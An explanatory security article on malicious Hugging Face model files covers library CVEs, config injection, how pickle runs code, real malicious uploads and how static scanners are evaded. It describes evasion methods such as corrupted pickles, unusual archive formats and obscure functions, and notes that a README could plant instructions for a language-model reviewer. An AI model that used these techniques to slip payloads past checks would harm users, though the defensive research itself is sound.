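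That is about one malicious model in 7,700, so nearly all the repositories that these tools flag are probably harmless. An analyser is still worth running on a single repository because it can quickly locate a call to `eval` or a hidden download. But Bandit's results alone are not enough reason to approve or reject a model.

### Flaws that let code run without permission

So far, the user has had to give permission before the publisher's Python could run. In 2026, researchers found flaws in two of Hugging Face's libraries that removed this protection.

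The first group of flaws was in diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and sound, which has about 7 million downloads a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traced them all to one design mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step. An attacker could run code without permission by making the loading step find a file that the check had not covered.

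Each flaw has an identifier in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

- **CVE-2026-44827** came from a disagreement about file names. If the user had not asked for custom code, the loading step could still pick up a file with a particular name, which the check ignored. NVD's *CVE-2026-44827*, the US government's record, lists version 0.37.0 as affected.
- **CVE-2026-45804** involved a gap of about 0.3 seconds between two downloads. The library checked the settings from the first, and an attacker could change the repository before the second. NVD's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) covers versions before 0.38.0.
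- **CVE-2026-44513** covers three related cases. In one, a user took a model from one repository and its code from another, and the library checked the wrong repository's file list. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a folder on their own computer, so the library skipped the download step and the check with it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) lists every version before 0.38.0 as affected.

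The flaw with local folders could affect even careful users. A company might download a repository, scan its weights and load it from an internal folder so that nothing could change. In the affected versions, loading from a local folder switched off the check for custom code. An attacker would find it hard to use the 0.3-second gap against one chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could expect a few of its many downloads to fall within it. Pinning closes the gap because both downloads then use the same version.

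Hugging Face fixed all of these in diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May.

The second library was Transformers itself. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, which an attacker could exploit with only a malicious `config.json`. Transformers copied nearly every setting from this file into the model's configuration, including settings meant only for the library's own use. One of these could name another Hugging Face repository as the source of faster code for part of the model. Transformers then downloaded and ran that code, even with `trust_remote_code` off.

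The model's own repository did not need to contain any Python. The attack would have been one line in a settings file, which people rarely read closely. A reviewer who saw only Safetensors weights and ordinary settings files in the file list could have approved the repository.

Pluto Security says the flaw affected Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had the optional `kernels` package installed. The official description, reproduced in *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers every version before 5.3.0. Pluto's account is more detailed and traces the vulnerable code to a change made in August 2025. The difference hardly matters to users, because the fix in either case is to upgrade to version 5.3.0 or later.

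That version ignores the dangerous private settings. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for this kind of code unless the code comes from Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organisation. Hugging Face used a denylist, a list of settings that a downloaded file may not change, which protects users only if Hugging Face's developers have thought of every dangerous setting. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist, a list of the only settings that a downloaded file may change.

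Downloads of the `kernels` package are a better guide to the flaw's reach than downloads of Transformers, because a victim needed both and also had to load a malicious model. Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in roughly six months, which greatly overstates the number of people at risk. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. Pluto fairly notes that `kernels` users often run valuable GPU servers. It does not report any real attack that used the flaw.

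Users also had little chance to learn that they needed the update. Hugging Face released it on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto's first report, and mentioned a security problem in one line of the release notes, among routine changes. The public CVE record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Zaban and Shani also found a Transformers flaw that takes effect after the user gives permission. In some cases the library checks one version of a repository and then runs Python from a newer one. It prints a warning but does not stop. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and users can avoid it by pinning the version.

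Pluto recommends updating the library and loading models in a container with no passwords and no outgoing network access, so that code that gets past the check can't steal passwords or send data out.

### Malicious settings and language-model reviewers

CVE-2026-4372 was unusually severe, but configuration files can be dangerous in other ways. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines settings that make a program open a local file, contact a website or fetch something from another repository. In one example, a malicious configuration determines which pickle file Transformers' own code loads, so the attacker does not have to supply any Python.

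The researchers first searched 150,000 Hugging Face repositories with simple rules. The rules flagged settings whose names contained words such as "url" or "file", and values that looked like web addresses or file paths. They also flagged any configuration in which `_name_or_path`, a setting that often records where a model came from, did not match the repository's name.

The rules found 13,091 repositories with suspicious file settings, 1,324 with suspicious web addresses and 35,761 with references to other repositories. Most of the last group are probably harmless, because when someone publishes an adapted Qwen model, the setting may still contain Qwen's name.

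The researchers built ConfigScan to sort these results. One language model reads the configuration and a summary of the README, and proposes ways the settings could do harm. Another scores how convincing each proposal is, and the two repeat the process for each suspected problem. The researchers tried ConfigScan on 1,000 of the flagged repositories. It left two flagged and cleared 998, and a manual check also found the 998 to be safe.

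Both of the remaining repositories were named `RagRetriever` and referred to unknown repositories. One belonged to an account called `HuggingWorm`, a name that seems more likely to have been chosen by a security researcher for a demonstration than by a criminal trying to hide.

Cutting 1,000 warnings to two would save a reviewer days of work. But the test included only repositories that the simple rules had already flagged, so it cannot show how many malicious ones the rules had missed. Two positive cases are also too few to show how reliably the language model recognises an attack. The researchers did not run ConfigScan on a set of known malicious files.

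Giving the README to a language model adds a further risk, because the attacker wrote it and could include a plausible explanation for a strange setting, or even instructions to the reviewing model. It is safer to let the model flag lines for a person to examine, but not to let it approve a repository by itself.

Fixed rules work better for settings that should never appear. Pluto recommends rejecting any configuration with unexpected settings whose names begin with an underscore, which usually marks a private setting in Python. The rule needs an exception for `_name_or_path`, which is common in legitimate files. A company that uses only a few model designs could go further by listing every setting those designs need and having a person review any others.

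## The nullifAI models of 2025: a program inside a weights file

The ARTEX agent put its program in Python files and also in two pickle files. The pickle copies did not depend on `trust_remote_code`, because loading a pickle file can run a program hidden in it. In January 2025 the software security company ReversingLabs reported two models with programs hidden in pickle files to Hugging Face, whose scanner had not marked either as unsafe. ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI.

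### How pickle rebuilds an object

Programmers use pickle to save a Python object, such as a list or a trained model, and load it later. The file holds instructions for rebuilding the object. When a user loads the file, a part of Python called the pickle machine goes through these instructions in order and runs each one as soon as it reads it. It keeps unfinished work on a stack, a pile where instructions add and remove items at the top.

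*Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. But two of its instructions can together make the user's computer do almost anything that Python can do. `GLOBAL` fetches a function by name from the Python software on that computer, and `REDUCE` calls a function with arguments from the file.

This complete pickle file is 29 bytes long and prints "hello" when somebody loads it. It follows a hand-written example in the Python documentation for *pickle*.

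```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

The letters `c`, `S`, `t` and `R`, the opening bracket and the full stop are instructions. The rest is data for them.

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| `c` (`GLOBAL`) | Fetches the function `print` from Python's built-in functions | `print` |
| `(` (`MARK`) | Marks the place where a group of items begins | `print`, mark |
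| `S` (`STRING`) | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, mark, `'hello'` |
| `t` (`TUPLE`) | Bundles everything above the mark into one set of arguments | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| `R` (`REDUCE`) | Takes off the arguments and the function, calls the function and adds its result | `None` |
| `.` (`STOP`) | Ends the loading and returns the top item | empty |

The word appears on the screen when `REDUCE` runs, before loading has finished. `print` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", so loading the file also returns `None`.

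Newer files often contain `STACK_GLOBAL` instead of `GLOBAL`. Qin and colleagues explain that both fetch a function, but `STACK_GLOBAL` takes the names of the function and its module from the stack. A reviewer therefore has to work out what was on the stack at that moment, instead of reading the function's name right after the instruction as with `GLOBAL`.

An infected file can still return the right object. If it returned `None` instead of a model, the user would notice that something was wrong. Trail of Bits showed this with Fickling, its tool for inspecting and editing pickle files, by adding a harmless print command to a file that held a short list. Loading the file printed "Hello World!" and then returned the list as usual. `STOP` returns only the top item on the stack, so anything the added call left below it made no difference.

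A pickle file can name only functions that already exist on the user's computer. This hardly limits an attacker because, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, Python's built-in `exec` runs any text as a program, and the file can supply the text. `GLOBAL` can also do harm without `REDUCE`, because importing a Python module runs the statements in it.

### How `__reduce__` puts a call into the file

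Nobody has to write these instructions by hand. When Python saves an object, it can ask the object how to rebuild it, through a method called `__reduce__`. The method returns a function and the arguments for it. This short program produces a file that does the same as the example above:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
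pickle.loads(data)
```

To save the object, `pickle.dumps` calls `__reduce__`, which returns `print` and "hello". It then writes instructions to fetch `print` and call it with "hello". Nothing appears on the screen until `pickle.loads` carries out those instructions. The saved data doesn't contain the `Greeting` class or refer to it, so the instructions also work on a computer that has never had the class.

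The method has a legitimate use because some objects are more than plain data, and the easiest way to restore them is to call the function that made them. In a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Zhou (2024) examined an ordinary file that stores a small vocabulary with a number for each word. The file uses `GLOBAL` to fetch `OrderedDict`, a standard Python container, and `REDUCE` to create an empty one. Later instructions fill it with words.

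Ordinary PyTorch models also contain such calls, for example to rebuild their arrays of weights, so rejecting every file with `GLOBAL` and `REDUCE` would rule out nearly every pickle model. It is more useful to check which functions the file calls and with what arguments. A call to `OrderedDict` is routine, but there is no good reason for a model to start a command line.

Next to a pickle file on its website, Hugging Face lists the functions and classes that the file imports. To see the arguments, a reviewer can run `python -m pickletools` followed by the file name, which prints the file's instructions without carrying them out. The similar command `python -m pickle` loads the file to display its contents, so it would run any code hidden inside. PyTorch usually puts a model's pickle file inside a ZIP archive, which the reviewer has to unpack first.

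### Why PyTorch adopted an unsafe format

Pickle was convenient because it comes with Python, so PyTorch's developers needed no extra software, and because it can save custom objects. Researchers could stop a long training run, save everything and continue later, or send the file to a colleague. Trail of Bits lists these advantages and finds the format's popularity unsurprising.

The danger of loading untrusted pickle files was known long before 2025. Python's developers had removed pickle's remaining safety checks in version 2.3, released in 2003, because nobody had done the analysis needed to show that loading a stranger's file could be safe. The Python documentation now says to unpickle only trusted data, and PyTorch's manual page for *torch.load*, the function that loads models, says never to load data from an untrusted source.

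This advice suits researchers who load their own training runs, but it is much harder to follow on a public hub, where most people download models from strangers. In January 2021, Trail of Bits urged PyTorch's maintainers to switch to a safer format. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding more warnings, but that users were responsible for checking that third-party models were trustworthy. They checked the models on PyTorch Hub, their own small collection, for quality and usefulness, but did not carefully audit the code or look into the publishers.

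PyTorch has since gone further, and from version 2.6 its loader by default refuses any function not on a list of permitted ones. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change*. When ReversingLabs found the nullifAI models, most PyTorch users still had the old default.

### The two models

One repository was `glockr1/ballr7`. The other belonged to the account `who-r-u0000`, and its model name was a long row of zeros. Neither imitated a well-known model. Each contained two malicious files in PyTorch's format.

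The harmful program was at the start of the pickle instructions. It checked the operating system and then opened a reverse shell to a hardcoded address. A reviewer who disassembled the file would have found readable Python text near the top, where a model's weights and settings should be.

The files were also compressed as 7z archives rather than the ZIP archives that PyTorch normally uses. Their pickle instructions broke off with an error shortly after the harmful program, so the files could never produce a complete model.

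The 7z archive made the files harder to scan, but also much less dangerous. PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open a 7z file, so a user who tried it would have got an error before any pickle instruction ran. The malicious code would have run only if the user unpacked the archive and loaded the contents separately. In May 2025 ReversingLabs itself wrote that the models "weren't fully functional".

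In its 6 February announcement, ReversingLabs (2025) said the files appeared to be a "proof of concept" and not an active threat. Nobody has publicly identified the uploader. Karlo Zanki, the engineer who wrote the research report, still considered the method a real threat to developers because hubs exist for people to share files, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*.

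### Why a broken file can still do harm

A damaged pickle file can still run code, because the pickle machine executes each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first. Suppose somebody adds a meaningless byte to the print example, just before the final full stop. The machine fetches `print`, collects the argument and calls the function, which prints "hello" on the screen. It then reaches the bad byte and stops with an error.

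ReversingLabs tested this with harmless files. The researchers first made a valid pickle file that created a small text file when loaded, and PickleScan gave the expected warning. They then inserted one instruction near the end, which broke the pickle file. PickleScan now reported an error but no dangerous function. When they loaded the broken file, Python also reported an error, but the text file had still been created.

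PickleScan first checked that the whole file was valid and looked for dangerous functions only if it was, while Python ran each instruction as it read it. An attacker could therefore put a harmful call first and corrupt the file after it, so that Python ran the call before reaching the corrupted part and PickleScan never looked for it.

The test only partly explains why the two real models got past PickleScan. ReversingLabs thought the likely reason was the 7z archive, which PickleScan could not open at the time. If so, the scanner never reached the broken instructions. But the test shows that it would probably have missed the program even if it had unpacked the archive.

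The program in a malicious file can run even if loading ends in an error. Users may well mistake the error for an interrupted download and try again, which would run the program a second time. After an untrusted pickle file fails to load, it makes sense to inspect it with `pickletools` before doing anything else. If the file contains a reverse shell and the machine held passwords or keys, the machine's owner should replace them.

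If a scanner cannot read a file to the end, it should report "could not check" and list any dangerous functions it found before the failure. A company that automatically approves any file that has no warnings would treat this result as a pass, unless it has a separate rule for incomplete scans.

### Removal and repair

ReversingLabs reported the two models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. It also changed PickleScan to find threats in broken files. Version 0.0.20 of the scanner added support for 7z archives, according to the change log in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*.

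These changes fixed the two weaknesses ReversingLabs had described. But PickleScan still had to recognise every archive format PyTorch could open and every function an attacker might call, and researchers soon found more gaps of both kinds.

### JFrog's hundred models of 2024

Similar models had appeared on Hugging Face before the nullifAI models. In early 2024, the security company JFrog was scanning every new model on the site several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with harmful programs inside, not counting false alarms. About 95% of the models JFrog flagged were in PyTorch's format, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

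The best-known model was `baller423/goober2`. JFrog used Fickling to extract the program that someone had inserted through `__reduce__`. The program opened a reverse shell to an address belonging to KREONET, a South Korean research network. Soon afterwards JFrog found the same program, with a different address, in `star23/baller13`. That repository's model card included a warning not to download the model.

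Both clues suggest that researchers were responsible, and JFrog thought so too. But researchers demonstrating a weakness usually make the model do something harmless, such as open the calculator. A reverse shell gives a stranger control of the machine, even if that stranger is a researcher. Users complained about another of `star23`'s models, apparently after running it, and Hugging Face blocked it.

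To find out what the people behind the program wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, an isolated computer with fake secrets and a data scientist's typical software, and connected it to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, and nobody sent a command. The people behind the program may have been researchers who only wanted to see whether the method worked, or attackers who recognised the trap or had no interest in this machine.

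The figure of 100 should be read cautiously for the same reason. JFrog describes these models as carrying real, harmful programs, but also says that most "malicious" uploads on Hugging Face come from researchers and bug bounty hunters. It doesn't say how many of the 100 came from them. The number is good evidence that the method worked and that many people were trying it, but it is not a count of criminal attacks.

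There may be a link to nullifAI. The name `ballr7` resembles `baller13` and `baller423`, and in both cases the program chose its reverse shell according to the operating system. The same person could have uploaded them all, or somebody could have copied an earlier model. ReversingLabs does not comment on the resemblance.

### Working attacks through model files

Intent is clearer in other cases. When PyTorch changed its default loader, mikaylagawarecki cited an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who had sabotaged large training runs partly by putting malicious code into saved models. A rule to load only colleagues' files would not have helped, because the attacker was an insider.

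On 19 May 2025, somebody published three packages on PyPI, the site where Python programmers get most of their libraries. The packages were presented as tools for Alibaba's AI services but contained nothing useful. Two of them included a PyTorch model with a program inside, and a script in the package loaded the model automatically. The program collected the user's name, network address and Git settings. It also looked up the name of the user's employer in AliMeeting, a video-conferencing program popular in China, so ReversingLabs concluded that the targets were probably Chinese developers.

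The packages were online for less than a day and had about 1,600 downloads in total. JFrog found the attack independently and described it in *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025). The attacker could have put the same program in an ordinary Python file, since a package can run code anyway. ReversingLabs suspects the attacker chose a model file because most security tools were only beginning to look inside such files. A review of a software package should therefore include any model files that come with it, even if the team never meant to download a model.

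Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes another group of files, this time on Hugging Face. When a user loaded one, it downloaded a program that let the attacker control the computer remotely. The program was built with VShell, a tool made for authorised security tests that criminals now also use. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about these files. Two were only 495 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model.

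### The 10.2 KB Qwen2 model

File size would also have exposed a fake model that appeared on Hugging Face in March 2026, about six months before the larger campaign of fake Qwen2 models began. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the repository, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`. Its `config.json` specified a Qwen2 model with 24 layers, which the report estimates would need about 300 MB of weights. The weights file was only 10.2 KB and contained a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore.

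The scanners missed the command, although it was in plain text, because the file was a TAR archive, a format that old versions of PyTorch used to save models. According to the report, scanners expected the modern ZIP format and either failed on the older one or skipped it.

This trick was more dangerous than the 7z archive of 2025 because PyTorch could still open TAR files. A victim only had to load the model in the usual way, without unpacking it first, using a version or setting of PyTorch that allowed the call. The default loader since version 2.6 should have refused the call.

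The model was online for three days and had 108 downloads before somebody reported it and Hugging Face took it down. At that point, the scan results on its page read "No issue" or "Queued". The report counts both as failures, but only "No issue" was a wrong answer, since "Queued" meant that the scanner had not finished. A team that lets a model through while a scan is still queued is making that decision without the scanner's result.

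It is unclear whether this was an attack or a test. The uploader made 12 changes in two days, which looks like someone trying out versions, and the organisation's name contains the word "Testing". But the settings file presented the model as Qwen2, and the connection led to a real server. The report treats it as an attack. It lists the uploader's account name, `NoSpaceAvailable`, but does not identify the uploader or any victim.

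Checking the size is quick and catches a file that contains little except the attack, but it fails if an attacker adds the program to a complete model. Trail of Bits did this in 2021 with a model from PyTorch's official tutorial. Loading the altered model listed the files in the current folder and sent them to another computer.

A label such as "test" is no more reliable than a download count. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examined a repository called `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, whose name suggested an experiment. When Ali loaded its two pickle files in a controlled environment, they started a command line, collected environment variables, read the system's list of user accounts and connected to several outside servers. Even if this was a researcher's test, it gathered information that could include a stranger's passwords.

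Hugging Face had marked that repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it. JFrog had described the same policy in 2024, when the site warned users about dangerous pickle files but let them decide whether to download them. The warning appears on the repository's page, so nobody may see it when a script downloads the model automatically. A company that relies on Hugging Face's scans therefore has to make its script check the scan result and stop if the model is marked unsafe.

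## PickleScan and its rivals: how well static scanners detect malicious files

Hugging Face's "unsafe" label depends on scanners that can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. PickleScan, which missed the nullifAI models, is the most widely used scanner for pickle files. Like its main open-source rivals, ModelScan and Fickling, it uses static analysis.

### From a file to a verdict

A static scanner for pickle files works in three steps.

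1. It finds the pickle data. For most PyTorch models, the scanner has to open the ZIP archive and pick out `data.pkl`, the file with the pickle instructions.
2. It lists the functions that the instructions would import. Hugging Face does this with Python's `pickletools`.
3. It compares each function with a list. A scanner with a denylist raises an alarm if the function is on the list, and a scanner with an allowlist raises one if it is not.

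If a model imports the harmless `OrderedDict` and also `os.system`, which runs a command on the user's computer, both denylist and allowlist scanners should catch `os.system`. If another model imports a function from a little-known biology library, a denylist scanner will pass the file even if the function is dangerous, and an allowlist scanner will flag the file even if the function is harmless.

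### PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling

ModelScan, from Protect AI, uses a denylist and also checks models in Keras and TensorFlow formats, which come from two other machine-learning libraries. Fickling uses an allowlist. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that people who download public models have little or no protection against malicious files, despite Hugging Face's warning tags.

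PickleScan uses both a denylist and an allowlist. It marks functions on the denylist as dangerous, accepts those on the allowlist, and marks the rest as suspicious, leaving the user to decide about those. Hugging Face had a similar internal tool before it began working with PickleScan's developer.

Security researchers disagree about whether denylists or allowlists are better. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) defends denylists, arguing that a strict allowlist slows teams down and tempts developers to turn off the check. JFrog sells a scanner that uses a denylist its own researchers maintain, so it has a commercial interest in this position. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out that so many ordinary functions call a dangerous one internally that nobody can list them all. But they also doubt that one allowlist could work for every model, because each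 machine-learning library needs its own functions and keeps adding new ones.

In October 2026, Qin and colleagues compared the three scanners on 1,051 pickle-based files (959 harmless and 92 malicious), a collection they called PickleBench.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
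| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner could not scan. PickleScan's rate is 0%, but it caught only 85 of the 92 malicious files because it could not scan the other seven. ModelScan caught 76, could not scan nine, and wrongly passed seven. A company that used ModelScan and automatically accepted any file that did not trigger a warning would have let in the other 16.

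Fickling flagged almost every file because its default allowlist has only a few Python built-ins, such as `set` and `bool`, while nearly every real model needs functions from a machine-learning library. A Fickling warning on a PyTorch model is therefore almost no evidence of an attack, although Fickling is still useful for disassembling a pickle file.

PickleScan's false-positive rate of 25.1%, from an earlier part of the study, was measured on 706 of the 959 harmless files. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of these and had labelled the other 21 unsafe, so they were not a random sample of its models. The rate was slightly higher on the full benchmark.

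### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Hugging Face runs five scanners, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). PickleScan, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner look for attacks in model files. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus engines, look for malware in general.

ClamAV scans every file whenever a repository changes, but Hugging Face's documentation warns that it does not cover pickle exploits, so a clean result is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe. Guardian benefits from bug hunters' reports, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false positives, because Hugging Face had observed that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

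Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's pickle scan results for the popular recent repositories in their survey. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

"Safe" means the scan found nothing that its lists flag. Hugging Face describes the scan as "not 100% foolproof" and says users remain responsible for checking files. It maintains the lists on a best-effort basis and does not actively audit Python packages.

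A "caution" label usually calls for a closer look at the imports listed beside the file. About a third of the files had this label, so a company that blocked them all would lose many popular models. If it ignored the label, it would accept functions nobody had judged safe.

The researchers inspected all 21 files labeled "Unsafe" by hand and found no attack. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. They used `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use `getattr` to reach a dangerous function, but these files used it only to rebuild the models.

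A file may also have no label. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing malware badge can mean the scan is running, is waiting to start or has failed. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid pickle scan result, about 7% of the pickle files in their survey.

Wrong warnings also affect publishers. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, the owners of a model from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, asked how to contest an "unsafe" label that they were fairly sure was wrong. The reply linked to a documentation page with instructions to send an email.

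### How malicious files get past a scanner

A scanner can fail at any of its three steps. It may not find the pickle data, it may stop on an error before it has listed the functions in that data, or its own list of dangerous functions may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested four scanners for all three failures: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online scanner.

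To test the first step, the researchers looked for every way that five machine-learning libraries can get from a model file to pickle instructions. For example, a library might open one archive inside another or decompress a file before reading it. They used a program to trace calls from each library's official loading functions to pickle, then read the code by hand. They found 22 loading paths.

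They then made a malicious file for each path. Every file called `os.system`, which all four scanners could detect, so a miss meant the scanner had not found the pickle data. Nineteen of the 22 files got past all four scanners. Protect AI's scanner did best, but it handled only three, some only partly.

Changing the libraries solves only part of the problem, because some of these paths are intentional. Keras closed one after the researchers reported it. The maintainers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, replied that loading an archive inside an archive was intended. Nvidia fixed one path in NeMo, its toolkit for speech and language models, but put off fixing another for a year because the fix would have made the software unusable.

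For the second step, the researchers looked for differences in how scanners and libraries handle faulty files. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which can read some faulty files that Python's standard reader can't. A scanner that uses the standard reader can therefore crash on a file that PyTorch loads normally. The researchers found nine faults of this general kind, and seven of them got a malicious file past all four scanners.

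The third step depends on the list. Every scanner's list includes `eval`, but a function with a harmless name may pass its input to `eval`. Liu and colleagues searched for such functions in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, three common packages for calculation and data analysis. PyTorch needs NumPy and SymPy, so most PyTorch users already have them.

Their program first checked whether a function's input could reach a dangerous call. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote a test for each candidate, and the program ran the test to see whether it worked. This produced 104 usable functions, and the researchers found another 29 by hand. Of these 133 functions, 129 could run code, read or write files, or connect to a network. The other four could stand in for `getattr`.

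Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the 133, and the other three missed nearly all of them. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan did list the imported functions for the user to judge. But many of the names look harmless, and few users would know that a function for formatting error messages, for example, can also run a program.

These figures show how scanners perform against a skilled attacker who has studied them, not how many of the malicious files on Hugging Face they miss. Many attackers use well-known functions. *Models Are Codes* found 27 uses of `exec`, 23 of `eval` and 18 of system-command functions in pickle models on Hugging Face in 2024, but it searched for functions already known to be risky, so it would have missed less familiar ones.

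### Repairs to PickleScan and new gaps

Other researchers found the same weaknesses in PickleScan. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reports four flaws, which PickleScan's developer had fixed by version 0.0.23. One flaw made PickleScan overlook a second pickle file inside a model if that file had an unusual extension. Two others involved altered ZIP archives that PyTorch could still open. The fourth let a pickle file install a malicious package through a function that PickleScan did not block.

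Liu and colleagues found their gaps in version 0.0.26, which already included these repairs. JFrog reported three more flaws in June 2025, one at each step of the scan. In the first, PickleScan used a file's name to determine how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents. In the second, an error in an archive stopped the scan, but PyTorch could still load the file.

The third flaw caused PickleScan to label some malicious imports as suspicious instead of dangerous. Its denylist included a Python module that can start other programs, but PickleScan did not apply the rule to some of that module's submodules. Version 0.0.31 fixed all three flaws in September 2025.

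JFrog recommends removing a model if its scan fails for any reason. This rule would have blocked files that made PickleScan crash, even if no one knew which trick the attacker had used. It would not have helped if the scanner finished normally but missed a dangerous function. The security company Corgea reported in a 2026 advisory that PickleScan 1.0.3, released that February, still left several parts of Python's standard library off its denylist.

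By July 2026, scanners caught more of the 2025 examples. Pradhan and colleagues report that six of eight tools, which included static scanners and tools that load the file, detected one of Liu and colleagues' malicious models. But when they tried 57 examples built on overlooked functions, the open-source PickleScan caught only seven and ModelScan caught none. Fickling caught all 57, as expected from its very short allowlist.

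The loading paths were still a problem in October 2026. Qin and colleagues made seven malicious files from Liu and colleagues' descriptions, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not scan any of them. PickleScan's 0% false-negative rate excludes these files.

Pradhan and colleagues also built a benchmark, PickleBench, which is unrelated to Qin and colleagues' collection of the same name. They made its 3,000 malicious files by adding attacks to 1,000 harmless models in three ways. Each attack also requires the user to install a package or download an extra file that the model's instructions call for.

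PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling detected them all but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models. When the researchers uploaded examples to Hugging Face, the site's version of PickleScan marked two of the three kinds of attack as suspicious, and its other four scanners flagged nothing.

The attack that all five missed replaces a trusted part of Python with a malicious copy. The model file then calls a function on many allowlists. A scanner that reads only the model file cannot detect that the function on the user's computer is no longer the original. The reviewer has to check both the model and the packages that its model card lists for installation.

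PickleScan caught none of the malicious files in one of the two benchmarks named PickleBench, and every malicious file it could scan in the other. The benchmarks used different attacks, but how they counted detections probably mattered too. Qin and colleagues counted a warning about an unknown import as a detection, while Pradhan and colleagues seem to have counted only warnings about dangerous imports. A company that uses PickleScan has to make the same choice when it decides how to handle a "suspicious" result.

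### How DITTO judges what a function is for

Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, to find out what a pickle file would do with each function. It works as follows.

1. DITTO opens the file with the library that the user would use, such as PyTorch, but takes over just before the pickle instructions run. It therefore finds the same pickle data as the library, however many archives surround it.
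2. It goes through the instructions in order and keeps track of the stack. It carries out routine instructions, such as adding a number to a list. When an instruction would import or call a function that is not on PyTorch's list of safe ones, DITTO puts a numbered placeholder on the stack and records what would have happened.
3. It works backwards from the recorded calls and changes, keeps every earlier step that contributed to them and drops the rest.
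4. A language model reads the remaining steps and decides whether they fit the normal rebuilding of a model. It answers "likely benign" or "likely malicious" and gives its reasons.

For the 29-byte pickle file that prints "hello", DITTO would create placeholder 1 for `print` and put "hello" on the stack. At `REDUCE`, it would create placeholder 2 and record it as "placeholder 1, called with 'hello'". Nothing would appear on the screen, but the record would show which function the file calls and with what argument.

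This extra information helps with functions like `getattr`. In a YOLO11 model, DITTO found that `getattr` fetched the `forward` method of the object detection component, which computes the component's output. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged the model, while DITTO correctly did not. In a malicious model called `bsidesSF-gordon-ramsey`, DITTO recorded 258 steps and reduced them to two, which showed the file passing a string of code to `eval`.

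Tracking the stack also exposes a trick that a list of names can miss. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table first, so that the number leads to a dangerous function. ModelScan passed both of the researchers' examples, and Fickling could not scan them. PickleScan flagged them because it did not recognise one of the imports, but did not work out which function the number led to. DITTO connected the table change to the later call.

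DITTO caught all 92 malicious files among the 1,051 in Qin and colleagues' PickleBench in each of three runs. It wrongly flagged about seven of the 959 harmless files per run, a false-positive rate of 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per file, about 20 times as long as PickleScan, and spent nearly all of that time waiting for the language model.

The third step improves accuracy as well as speed. When the researchers gave the language model the full record, false positives rose from seven to 50, and DITTO could not finish eight of the files.

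The choice of language model made an even bigger difference. DITTO normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that, for example, used a system command to print a message, so the model may have judged them harmless. A reviewer would still want a warning, because the same method could run a harmful command. Anyone who switches to a newer or cheaper language model would have to repeat the test.

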